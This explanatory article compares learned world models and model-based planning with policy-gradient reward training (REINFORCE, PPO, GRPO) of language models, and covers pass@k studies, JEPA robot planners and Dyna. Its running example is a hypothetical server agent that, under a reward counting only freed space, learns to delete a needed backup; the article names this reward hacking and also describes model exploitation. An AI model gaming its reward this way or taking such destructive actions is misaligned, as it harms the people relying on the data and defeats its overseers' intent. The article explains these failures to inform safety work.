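# Learned world models and model-based reinforcement learning compared with training language models by reward

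## What policies, rewards and world models are

AI developers now turn language models into agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. They do this largely through reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's attempts and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. This training does not require the model to predict what its actions will do. In a rival approach, the agent learns a world model, which predicts its surroundings, and chooses actions by their predicted consequences. It is an open question whether this approach can make agents more capable, and whether it would help or hinder oversight, meaning people's ability to see what a system is about to do and why, and to stop or correct it.

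### Observation, action and reward

Suppose an agent manages a server whose disk is nearly full. It can clear the cache, which frees enough space with probability 0.8 and otherwise has no effect. Or it can delete the backup folder, which always frees enough space, but with probability 0.3 somebody will need the backup later. Freeing enough space adds 1 to the agent's reward, and deleting a backup that somebody later needs subtracts 5.

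An agent's environment is everything it interacts with. At any moment the environment has a state, which *Scaling to Adapt* (2026), a paper on visual world models, defines as a description of its configuration, such as the positions and velocities of objects. For the server, the state would include the files on the disk, the running programs and arguably the plans of the people who use them. The agent rarely has access to the whole state. It receives an observation, such as a camera image or the output of a disk-usage command, and takes an action. The state changes, the agent receives a new observation, and the loop repeats.

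The environment's dynamics are the rule for how a state and an action lead to the next state. Because the outcome is often uncertain, the rule is written as transition probabilities, P(next state | state, action), where the bar means "given". On the server, P(space freed | disk full, clear cache) is 0.8.

A policy is an agent's rule for acting. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes it as π(action | history, task), which is the probability of each possible action given the task and all the observations and actions so far. The history matters because the latest observation may leave out something the agent saw ten steps earlier. For a language-model agent, the history is the text in its context window, and the action is the text it writes next, such as a shell command.

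Reward is a number that scores an action or a whole attempt. The return adds up the rewards of an attempt, often with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The server shows why the sum matters more than the first number in it. Deleting the backup earns 1 at once, against an average of 0.8 for clearing the cache, and the cost comes later if it comes at all. With no discounting, the possibilities are these:

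| Action | Outcome | Probability | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear the cache | Space freed | 0.8 | 1 |
| Clear the cache | No space freed | 0.2 | 0 |
| Delete the backup | Space freed, nobody needs the backup | 0.7 | 1 |
| Delete the backup | Space freed, somebody needs the backup | 0.3 | 1 − 5 = −4 |

Clearing the cache is therefore worth 0.8 on average, and deleting the backup is worth 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. These are the true values only because the designers counted the missing backup in the reward. If they had scored only free disk space, deletion would earn the full reward every time. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

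A model-free method learns from rewards without learning or consulting a predictor of the environment. The agent tries both commands many times, and training shifts it towards the one that brought the higher return. Policy-gradient methods, which are usual for language models, do this by making the actions in better-rated attempts more likely. The agent can end up clearing the cache without any estimate of how often people need backups. A model-based method learns or uses such a predictor, which in the server example consists of the numbers 0.8 and 0.3, and bases its decisions on it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), feedback improves the policy directly in model-free learning, while in model-based learning it also improves a model of transitions and rewards, from which the policy can then learn further.

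Both labels describe a method of training or acting, not what a network contains after training. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, cite evidence that navigation agents with model-free training developed something like internal maps.

### What counts as a world model

The idea of a world model goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. The term now covers very different systems. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from Fei-Fei Li's company, calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI" and sorts its uses by output: renderers produce images for people to look at, simulators produce states, and planners produce actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Physical Intelligence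 Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, instead distinguishes researchers by what they want a world model for. Some want it mainly for understanding, as a compact account of the entities and causes behind the present situation, while others want it for prediction and judge it by how well it predicts what happens next. The team puts understanding first.

These disagreements affect which systems count as world models. Vision-language-action models are robot controllers that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The World Labs scheme classes them as "planners", a kind of world model, while Zhu treats them as policies that do not explicitly model how the environment responds. A claim that world models beat reward training, or lose to it, means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

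In reinforcement learning, a world model is a learned predictor of what happens next, given the situation and a chosen action. This narrower sense of the term is the useful one for a comparison with reward training. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model in two parts. An encoder turns the history into a latent state, a vector of numbers that summarises the situation and that people cannot read directly. A predictor then takes the latent state and an action and gives a probability distribution over the next latent state, possibly along with the next observation, the reward, a safety cost and whether the episode ends.

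A world model can predict latent states accurately and still be useless. In Zhu's extreme example, the encoder maps every history to the same vector, so the predictor is always right but useless. Wang and colleagues describe a subtler failure, in which a summary contains enough to predict reward but omits a fact that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. For example, if the server agent's latent state recorded the amount of free space but not which folder held the only backup, the agent could predict disk usage perfectly and still miss that deleting that folder was unsafe.

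Policy and world model need not be separate networks. Zhu splits the joint probability of an action and its result into two factors:

P(action, next observation | history) = π(action | history) × P(next observation | history, action)

A policy chooses actions, and a world model predicts how the environment responds to them. In a log of server sessions, for example, commands alternate with outputs. A language model trained to predict the commands learns a policy. If it is trained to predict the outputs, it becomes a language world model, which predicts a software environment's responses as text. One network can learn both from the same log.

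Four other things resemble a world model closely enough to cause confusion, and each has cases near the border.

A hand-built simulator also computes what follows from an action, but people wrote its rules. An engineer can run a copy of the server in a sandbox, and a chess program can search ahead using the rules its programmers supplied. Both can plan without a learned predictor. Wang and colleagues point out that the difference affects how far to trust the result, since a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, while a learned one has the same gaps as its data. OmniDreams, a driving system described in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), combines the two. A learned model generates the sensor observations inside a simulator, AlpaSim, whose own services handle traffic and physics. Since written rules decide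 where the cars go, the whole system seems better described as a simulator with a learned camera.

A plain video generator predicts the next frame from the frames before it. It does not take actions as input, so, as Zhu observes, its prediction averages over whatever people did in the training videos. If it were trained on screen recordings of administrators at work, it would continue a recording in a typical way, which would not show what would happen if the agent deleted this folder now. The weather model GraphCast has the same limit because it predicts how hundreds of atmospheric variables change over time but does not take interventions as input.

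Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, is harder to classify because it generates video in real time in response to a user's input. World Labs still classes it as a renderer because it shows what a viewer would see and has no explicit three-dimensional structure. The Shanghai team gives more weight to its response to agents' actions, which makes it usable for interactive rollouts and training. Genie 3 is a world model under the reinforcement-learning definition. World Labs' objection is about whether its predictions are physically correct, which that definition doesn't require. The objection is still serious for anyone who wants to use Genie 3, because a model can produce convincing video without correctly tracking hidden objects or cause and effect.

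A value function gives the expected return from a state, or from taking an action in a state. On the server it consists of two numbers, 0.8 and −0.5, which are all the agent needs to choose correctly. The reasons can't be recovered from these numbers, since −0.5 would also be correct if people needed the backup half the time and the penalty for not having it were 3. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero is harder to classify. It learns an internal transition from one latent state to the next, together with rewards, values and a policy, but it never has to reconstruct the board or the screen. Wang and colleagues count it as a world model because its search repeatedly applies the learned transition to compare actions, whereas a value estimate without a learned transition would not qualify. That seems right, though the model's contents depend largely on what affects reward, and it may omit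 other facts about the environment.

The last related concept is a representation of the present state. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) distinguishes state, the internal representation of how things are, from dynamics, the way that representation changes, often in response to actions. Li and colleagues define "world model" in terms of state alone. A network contains a world model, in their sense, if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps its internal activations to a simplified description of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. They call the model learned only if no equally simple function could compute the same description directly from the input. They expressly leave the effects of actions to later work.

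A system can have a world model in either sense without having one in the other. Li and colleagues note that a lookup table could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe, but they would not say that it has a model of the game. They add that systems called world models in reinforcement learning do not necessarily contain one by their definition. A network can also represent the present state well but provide no way to find out what an action would do.

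A network trained on sequences of Othello moves is hard to classify. Researchers found a fairly concise mapping from its activations to the state of the board. The network outputs only moves, so it appears to represent the board without predicting the consequences of a move. However, if one appended a candidate move to the sequence and the mapping still held, it would show the board after that move, which is a prediction conditional on an action. The mapping alone doesn't show whether the network itself compares moves in this way.

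### Three uses of a world model

An agent can use a world model to plan, comparing the predicted consequences of possible actions before it acts. The server agent would use the model to predict the outcome of each command, then run the one with the better predicted outcome. Longer tasks require comparing whole sequences of actions. A rollout is a sequence of actions and their results, and in an imagined rollout the results come from the world model. The planner generates imagined rollouts for many candidate sequences and picks the one with the best predicted return. Zhu describes the common precaution of carrying out only the first action of the chosen sequence, then taking a fresh observation and planning again, so that real feedback keeps correcting the predictions. The agent keeps using the model for as long as it works, and each decision takes extra computation.

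An agent can also train its policy on imagined rollouts. The policy proposes an action, the world model supplies the next state, and a learned reward predictor or some other judge supplies the score. Ordinary reinforcement learning then improves the policy as though these events had happened. This is attractive because the agent can delete an imaginary backup a thousand times without doing any real damage. Once training ends, the policy may act without consulting the model. Wang and colleagues warn that it can still keep the biases of its imagined experience. If the model's estimate of the 0.3 was too low, for example, the policy may keep deleting backups after engineers have switched the model off. Both this kind of training and planning risk model exploitation, in which the chosen behaviour scores well only because the model is wrong.

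The remaining use of a world model is to evaluate another agent. The world model simulates the environment, the agent's policy chooses the actions, and a judge scores the results. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) separates this from training because the purpose is to check or rank candidate behaviour, not to improve it. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, trained a video model that responds to robot actions, ran several policies inside it and had a vision-language model score the resulting videos. The method preserved the policies' relative ranking, though highly realistic interaction with objects remained difficult.

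In *RoboWorld*, Jeon and Ye (2026) report much closer agreement with tests on real robots, with a correlation of 0.989 between the two sets of results and a rank correlation of 0.970. Part of their work addressed long rollouts, where a video model has to build on its own earlier, slightly faulty frames. They trained the model partly on frames it had generated itself, so that training more closely resembled use.

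Figures like these hold for the policies tested. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* cautions that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model. Wang and colleagues add that the evaluator should be sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates, because otherwise the two may share errors. A world model trained on the logs of careful administrators would have very few examples of deleted backups, so it might rank careful agents well but have almost no basis for judging an agent that deletes backups.

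## How language models are trained by reward

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of text. They adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or part of a word). Training reduces the loss, which is −log P(next token | preceding text) summed over all the text. The resulting base model has learned something about both what administrators type and how servers respond, because its training text includes records of shell sessions. Developers often continue with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same loss to a smaller set of good examples.

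Reward training requires a way to score the model's attempts. One option is a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences between answers. For many tasks, a program can check the outcome instead, and researchers call the resulting score a verifiable reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives test pass rates, proof validity and simulator scores as examples. It cites such rewards as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For the server agent, a script could read the free disk space at the end of the attempt and return 1 if there is enough.

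### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the expected return J, which is the average return over all possible attempts, weighted by how likely each one is under the current policy. To do so it needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. Since ∇P equals P × ∇log P, the gradient can be written as an average over attempts:

∇J = average of [R × ∇log P(attempt)]

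Here R is the attempt's return. The probability of an attempt is a product of two kinds of factor, the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log P(attempt) = Σ log π(action | history) + Σ log P(next observation | history, action)

The server's behaviour doesn't depend on the model's weights, so the second sum has a gradient of zero and drops out. This leaves the REINFORCE estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992:

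∇J ≈ average of [R × Σ ∇log π(action | history)]

In practice, the developers run a batch of attempts, score them, and make the actions in each attempt more likely in proportion to its return. They don't need to know that clearing the cache works with probability 0.8.

However, the estimate is noisy. Suppose the server agent makes eight attempts. By chance, it clears the cache six times, succeeding five times, and deletes the backup twice, succeeding both times. With a reward of 1 for freed space, clearing the cache gets five upward pushes and deletion gets two, so the update favours clearing the cache merely because the agent tried it more often. Subtracting a baseline from each reward, such as the average of 7/8, corrects this. Each success then counts +0.125 and the failure −0.875, so clearing the cache totals −0.25 and deletion +0.25. The update now favours deletion, which had the higher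 success rate.

Subtracting a suitable baseline from the reward gives an estimate of the advantage, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as how much better an action is than the average action in the same situation.

### PPO and GRPO

Attempts are expensive to generate, so developers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the attempts no longer come from the current policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) corrects for this with the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. For each token it maximises

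min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

where A is the advantage and the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Take ε = 0.2 and two commands that each start with probability 0.5. A successful deletion stops pulling its own probability up once that passes 0.6, and a failed cache clearing stops pushing its own probability down once that falls below 0.4. If an update has moved a probability the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the correction still goes ahead. Clipping therefore limits how far one batch can move the policy. The next batch starts from the new policy, so clipping doesn't prevent a steady drift over many batches.

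PPO usually gets its advantages from a learned value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out two difficulties with this. The value network is typically about as large as the language model itself, and it is hard to train accurately for every token when only the last token receives a reward. The paper introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without the value network. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the advantage of each attempt is

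A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the server agent makes eight attempts, four with each command, and the reward counts only freed space. The group mean is 7/8 = 0.875, and the standard deviation is √(0.875 × 0.125) ≈ 0.33.

| Command | Outcome | Attempts | Reward | Advantage of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear the cache | Space freed | 3 | 1 | +0.38 |
| Clear the cache | No space freed | 1 | 0 | −2.65 |
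| Delete the backup | Space freed | 4 | 1 | +0.38 |

The advantages add up to about −1.5 for clearing the cache and +1.5 for deleting the backup, so training makes deletion more likely. If a single weight set the log-odds of deletion and the learning rate were 1, this batch would raise the probability of deletion from 0.50 to about 0.55. The algorithm is working correctly, since deletion is the better way to earn this reward.

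Subtracting 5 whenever somebody later needs the backup would change the result only if the attempt stays open long enough for that to happen. Even then, nobody would need any of the deleted backups in about 24% of groups with four deletions (0.7⁴), and the update for those groups would be the same as the one above.

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the agent sensibly checked disk usage before the failed cache clearing, the tokens of that check also receive −2.65. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step separately. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores of the steps from that point on.

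GRPO uses one fewer network but needs more attempts, because it compares each attempt only with others at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. It made only one update per batch, so ρ stayed at 1 and clipping had no effect. It also included a KL penalty, a term that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model from before reward training. Training on questions from two English mathematics datasets raised accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. On CMATH, a Chinese benchmark outside the reward training data, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) later used the same advantage formula for a much larger model.

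### What the loss leaves out

An agent's attempt contains the reasoning and commands that the model writes, along with the outputs, error messages or search results that the environment returns. *CriticSearch* (2025), which trains search agents with GRPO, describes the usual practice of masking the text that the search engine returned, so that gradients pass only through the tokens that the model generated. The mask follows from the derivation of REINFORCE, where the environment's probabilities dropped out.

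In the failed server attempt, the model runs a command to clear the cache and gets a report that the disk is still full. The model's later tokens depend on this report, and the failure it describes lowers the reward. But no term in the loss rewards the model for predicting the report. An agent that was certain the command would work and one that gave it an 80% chance receive the same −2.65 if they wrote the same tokens. Developers can add a separate loss for predicting the environment's text, but standard reward training has none.

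The model may still predict command outputs well because its pretraining data included similar text, and these predictions may help its reasoning. Reward training can improve the predictions only indirectly, when better predictions lead the model to write commands that earn more reward.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

REINFORCE can only strengthen actions that the model tries. This raises the question of whether reward training adds abilities or makes the model more consistent at things it could already do. To test this, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reward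 training adds abilities, the trained model should stay ahead of its base model even when k is large.

To estimate pass@k without too much noise, they drew n attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one of them, which is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. They compared several model families on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

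| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model was far more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt, but there were slightly fewer problems it could solve at all. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

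The decline isn't universal. In a comparison of six algorithms, three scored above the base model on the test problems at pass@256, though by no more than 0.6 points. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20 and its starting model solved 23, but the trained model's 20 included one that the starting model had not solved. The data better support the claim that the boundary barely moved than the claim that it always shrinks.

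A model with 256 attempts may guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On grade-school mathematics, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test. The evidence that the trained model's solutions were already probable under the base model is weaker, because that analysis used only two problems.

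Distillation, in which a model trains on reasoning written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A distilled 7-billion-weight model beat its base model at every k. This suggests that the small network could learn more, but that its own attempts were a poor source to learn from.

The experiments covered models with up to 32 billion weights and tasks with a single answer, not agents that act, read the result and act again. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training and interaction over many turns might overcome the limit. Increasing the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 during training improved pass@128 somewhat, but the base model still scored higher.

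Some replies report that longer training can move the boundary. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and periodically reset the reference model in the KL penalty. They reported that it solved problems the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Extrapolating from the table would suggest the opposite, since more steps there meant a lower pass@256. The choice of tasks and the safeguards against drift therefore probably matter as much as the length of training.

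*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the finding for standard training and attributes it to a lack of training signal. If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. When the model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight has less than a 1% chance of containing a success, so the model learns almost nothing from the problems that most require new reasoning. The paper argues that choosing and ordering the training problems, called a curriculum, can expand the set of problems the model can solve. It applies a fair criterion, which is that the trained model must solve problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts.

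Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. Another 2025 paper, cited in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), argues in its title that language models "learn new skills in RL by composing old ones". For an agent, composing skills matters more than the pass@256 of a single step. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time, if errors are independent and it can't recover from them. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 60% of the time. The first agent could already do every step, and would eventually complete the task given enough attempts. But for practical purposes only the second agent can complete it, and it is reasonable to call that a new ability.

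### Loss of diversity

A theoretical result helps explain both the gains and the narrowing. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) proves that with rewards of 0 and 1 and no KL penalty, the basic policy-gradient loss is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct attempts. But the data keep changing, because as the policy improves, it finds correct solutions that were not in the original examples and is then trained on them.

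A path-finding experiment tested this. A very small, single-layer transformer received a start and a target in a network of 100 nodes and had to write a valid path between them. Further fine-tuning on the original paths reduced its accuracy on new pairs of nodes, whereas policy-gradient training increased it. So policy-gradient training can help a model generalise beyond the pairs it trained on, even though the model only imitates its own successful paths.

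The model's output also became less varied. The researchers drew 100 paths for each pair and counted the distinct correct ones. This number kept falling after the model had reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, until the model wrote only one distinct path per pair. By then, further training was also reducing accuracy on new pairs.

The cause is chance. Suppose two commands both free the disk every time. If one appears more often in a batch, the update makes it slightly more likely in the next. These updates average out to zero, but nothing restores an even split, so the policy drifts until one command has almost all the probability. The theorem covers the basic policy gradient. GRPO would stop updating in this case, because the advantages are all zero when every attempt in a group succeeds. It can still lose diversity earlier in training, while some attempts fail, which is consistent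 with the falling pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' GRPO experiment.

A KL penalty counteracts the drift by keeping the policy near the base model. In the path-finding experiments, it preserved diversity but limited training accuracy. Wang, Shen and colleagues explain that it also preserves the base model's mistakes, because a good action to which the base model gave a low probability can't become very likely. The penalty also seems unreliable. On real mathematics problems, Yue and colleagues found that a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

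Q-learning, another model-free method, did better than the policy gradient on path-finding when it received a reward for each step. It learns a value for each action, so equally good actions can keep equally high values. It retained several valid paths and was more accurate on new pairs. With a reward only for the final outcome, its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Researchers have rarely used Q-learning for language models, so it is unclear how much of this applies to large ones.

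### What current models can do

Reward training is part of how developers produce very capable agents. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that public models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. METR's original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update adds much longer tasks and shows some capabilities still improving exponentially.

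Results are weaker where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, as Newsroom America also reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at such tasks too. METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

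In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that they form 372 groups of related results, from about 4,000 problems the company had given the model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. New proofs on this scale show that such models can do more than repeat solutions people have already written.

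The largest gains are in areas with verifiable rewards, which suggests that reward training contributed to them, though it may not explain all of the progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and notes that both are natural targets for reinforcement learning because results can be checked automatically. Progress did not accelerate comparably on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that has not been a focus of such training, though Epoch AI cautions that there is little earlier data for comparison.

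That pattern suggests that reward training contributes, but so do other factors. The models also depend on pretraining, on software that lets them run code and use tools, and on a great deal of computation for each answer. The mathematics results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. To isolate the effect of reward training, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after that training, with the same tools and the same amount of computation per problem.

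## How an agent learns a world model and plans with it

Standard reward training masks the text that the environment returns. Developers who train a world model do the opposite and make that text the target. In Zhu's formulation, training maximises this sum over all the steps in a log:

Σ log P(next observation | history, action)

The same sum appeared in the derivation of REINFORCE, where it dropped out because it had no gradient. The log doesn't need to contain rewards, and a failed command is as good an example as a successful one. A model that predicts latent states often has a simpler loss, the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the real next observation.

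An agent needs a way to choose actions using its predictor. Some agents search through the predictions every time they act, others use the predictor beforehand to train a policy, and a few do both. The choice affects how much computation each decision takes and how easily people can give the agent a new objective.

### Planning before each action

In model-predictive control, the agent plans with imagined rollouts, carries out only the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again.

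Suppose the server agent has learned that clearing the cache frees enough space with probability 0.8 and never removes the backup. It has also learned that deleting the backup folder always frees enough space and removes the backup. To plan one step, it generates 1,000 imagined outcomes for each command. If the objective is "free space", an outcome scores 1 when there is enough space and 0 otherwise. About 800 of the outcomes for clearing the cache score 1, compared with all 1,000 for deleting the folder, so the agent deletes the backup.

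Suppose someone changes the objective to "free space and keep the backup". An outcome then scores 1 only if there is enough space and the backup still exists.

| Command | Predicted chance of enough space | Predicted chance that the backup remains | Score for "free space" | Score for "free space and keep the backup" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear the cache | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Delete the backup | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

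The agent now clears the cache, with no retraining and no change to its world model. By contrast, a policy that reward training had pushed towards deletion would need new attempts, scored by the new rule, to learn to stop deleting.

This advantage over language models is smaller than it may look, because a language-model policy takes the task as part of its input. Adding "keep the backup" to the prompt might well be enough. But the effect of a new instruction depends on how the policy's training generalised, whereas the planner calculates a score for every command under the new rule. For this to work, the world model has to predict whatever the new objective mentions. If it predicted only free disk space, no scoring rule could make the agent protect the backup.

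The agent plans again after each action because the result can make the rest of its plan unnecessary. Suppose it plans two commands ahead, and each attempt to clear the cache works with probability 0.8, independently of the other. Clearing the cache twice scores 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 under the new objective, and every sequence that includes deletion scores 0. The agent runs the first command and reads the disk usage. If there is enough space, it can skip the second command.

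Here the planner has only four sequences to compare. With ten commands and five steps there would be 100,000, and a robot arm's movements are continuous, so no planner could list them all. Many planners therefore use the cross-entropy method. They draw random action sequences, roll them out, keep the best few, and draw the next batch from a distribution centred on those. After several rounds the samples cluster around a good plan. Each decision requires a prediction for every step of every sequence in every round, so 500 sequences of ten steps over five rounds would take 25,000 predictions.

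### Planning towards a picture of the goal

Predicting every pixel of a camera image 25,000 times would be very slow. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, avoid this by predicting only latent states. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied the idea to robots. The researchers first trained an encoder on internet video to predict the latent states of missing parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with about 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of robot arm video, together with the arm's recorded positions. The videos included both failures and successes, and the training used no reward or task labels.

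The predictor takes the latent states so far, the arm's position and a movement, and outputs the next latent state, a grid of 16 × 16 vectors with 1,408 numbers each. Its loss adds up absolute differences, written ‖·‖₁:

loss = ‖predicted next latent − actual next latent‖₁ + ‖latent predicted by a two-step rollout − actual latent‖₁

In the second term the model has to build on its own prediction, which makes it less prone to errors that grow over a rollout. To set a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The planner uses the cross-entropy method to find the movements that minimise

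‖predicted final latent − latent of the goal photograph‖₁

and executes only the first of them before planning again. A new task therefore requires a new photograph but no further training, as with the changed objective on the server.

The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. In three tasks that involved moving the gripper to a given position, it came within 4 cm each time. When the task was to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, the researchers also supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, so people did part of the planning. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, the system took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for planning with generated pixels under comparable conditions.

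In October 2026, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues at Meta and academic institutes published a much larger successor, *RoboJEPA*. They trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion weights on 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours of recorded actions. They gave the planner only one photograph, of the final state. An 8-billion-weight model took several seconds to plan on multiple GPUs, so it still could not control a robot in real time.

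On a real arm, they compared the planner with two vision-language-action policies, π₀-FAST and π₀.₅:

| System | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π₀-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | Photograph | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | Photograph | 67% | 50% | 27% |

The planner did better at grasping and lifting, and the policies did better at the longest task. The systems received their goals in different forms and had different training, so these results don't cleanly compare planning with policies. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the policies failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in the policies' training data, which consists mainly of pick-and-place tasks. If so, some of the planner's lead comes from receiving its goal as a photograph instead of a sentence. A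 success rate of 27% at moving an object from one place to another is still low.

The more important result may be that the error of the world model falls predictably with training computation C. The curve is

error = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

where E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation and A, α and γ are fitted constants. The researchers fitted it to models with up to 2 billion weights. It then predicted the errors of the two larger models to within 0.0006 on real-robot data, compared with 0.0020 for an ordinary power law. However, the fitted value of E is close to the error the largest models already have, and the researchers conclude that further progress will probably need more varied data rather than more weights.

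A lower prediction error didn't always lead to better plans. When training included only two-step rollouts, larger models were not reliably better at moving a simulated arm around an obstacle, and a model with 300 million weights beat one with a billion. After the researchers lengthened the training rollouts to ten steps and added higher-resolution images, performance rose steadily with computation. Harder tasks also needed more computation. Simulated arms could move to a position after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, but needed about 10²² to push an object towards a target.

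Both robot systems predict a single next latent state, with no probabilities, which could mislead a planner when outcomes are uncertain. A model that minimises absolute error learns to predict the median outcome. If clearing the cache works 80% of the time, that outcome is success, and the planner would treat the command as certain to work. *From Generation to Simulation* describes a probabilistic version of JEPA that could represent several possible futures, but researchers have so far studied it only in theory and on toy problems.

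### Training a policy on imagined experience

An agent can avoid a long search at every step by doing the work in advance. Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, joined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one loop. After each real action, the agent updates its estimate Q of the action's value, and it also updates its world model. It then picks situations from its past, generates imagined outcomes from the model and applies the same value update to those:

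Q(state, action) ← Q(state, action) + α × [reward + γ × best Q in the next state − Q(state, action)]

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. In the simplest version, the world model is a table of what followed each action, so the agent learns it by recording outcomes, without computing gradients.

Suppose the server agent starts with Q = 0 for clearing the cache, has α = 0.1 and treats each attempt as complete after one command. One real success raises Q to 0.1. If the world model is accurate and gives an average reward of 0.8, ten imagined updates raise Q to about 0.56. Without the model, this would have taken ten more real attempts. If the model were wrong, Q would move towards the wrong value just as quickly. To act, the agent takes the action with the highest Q, which takes almost no computation.

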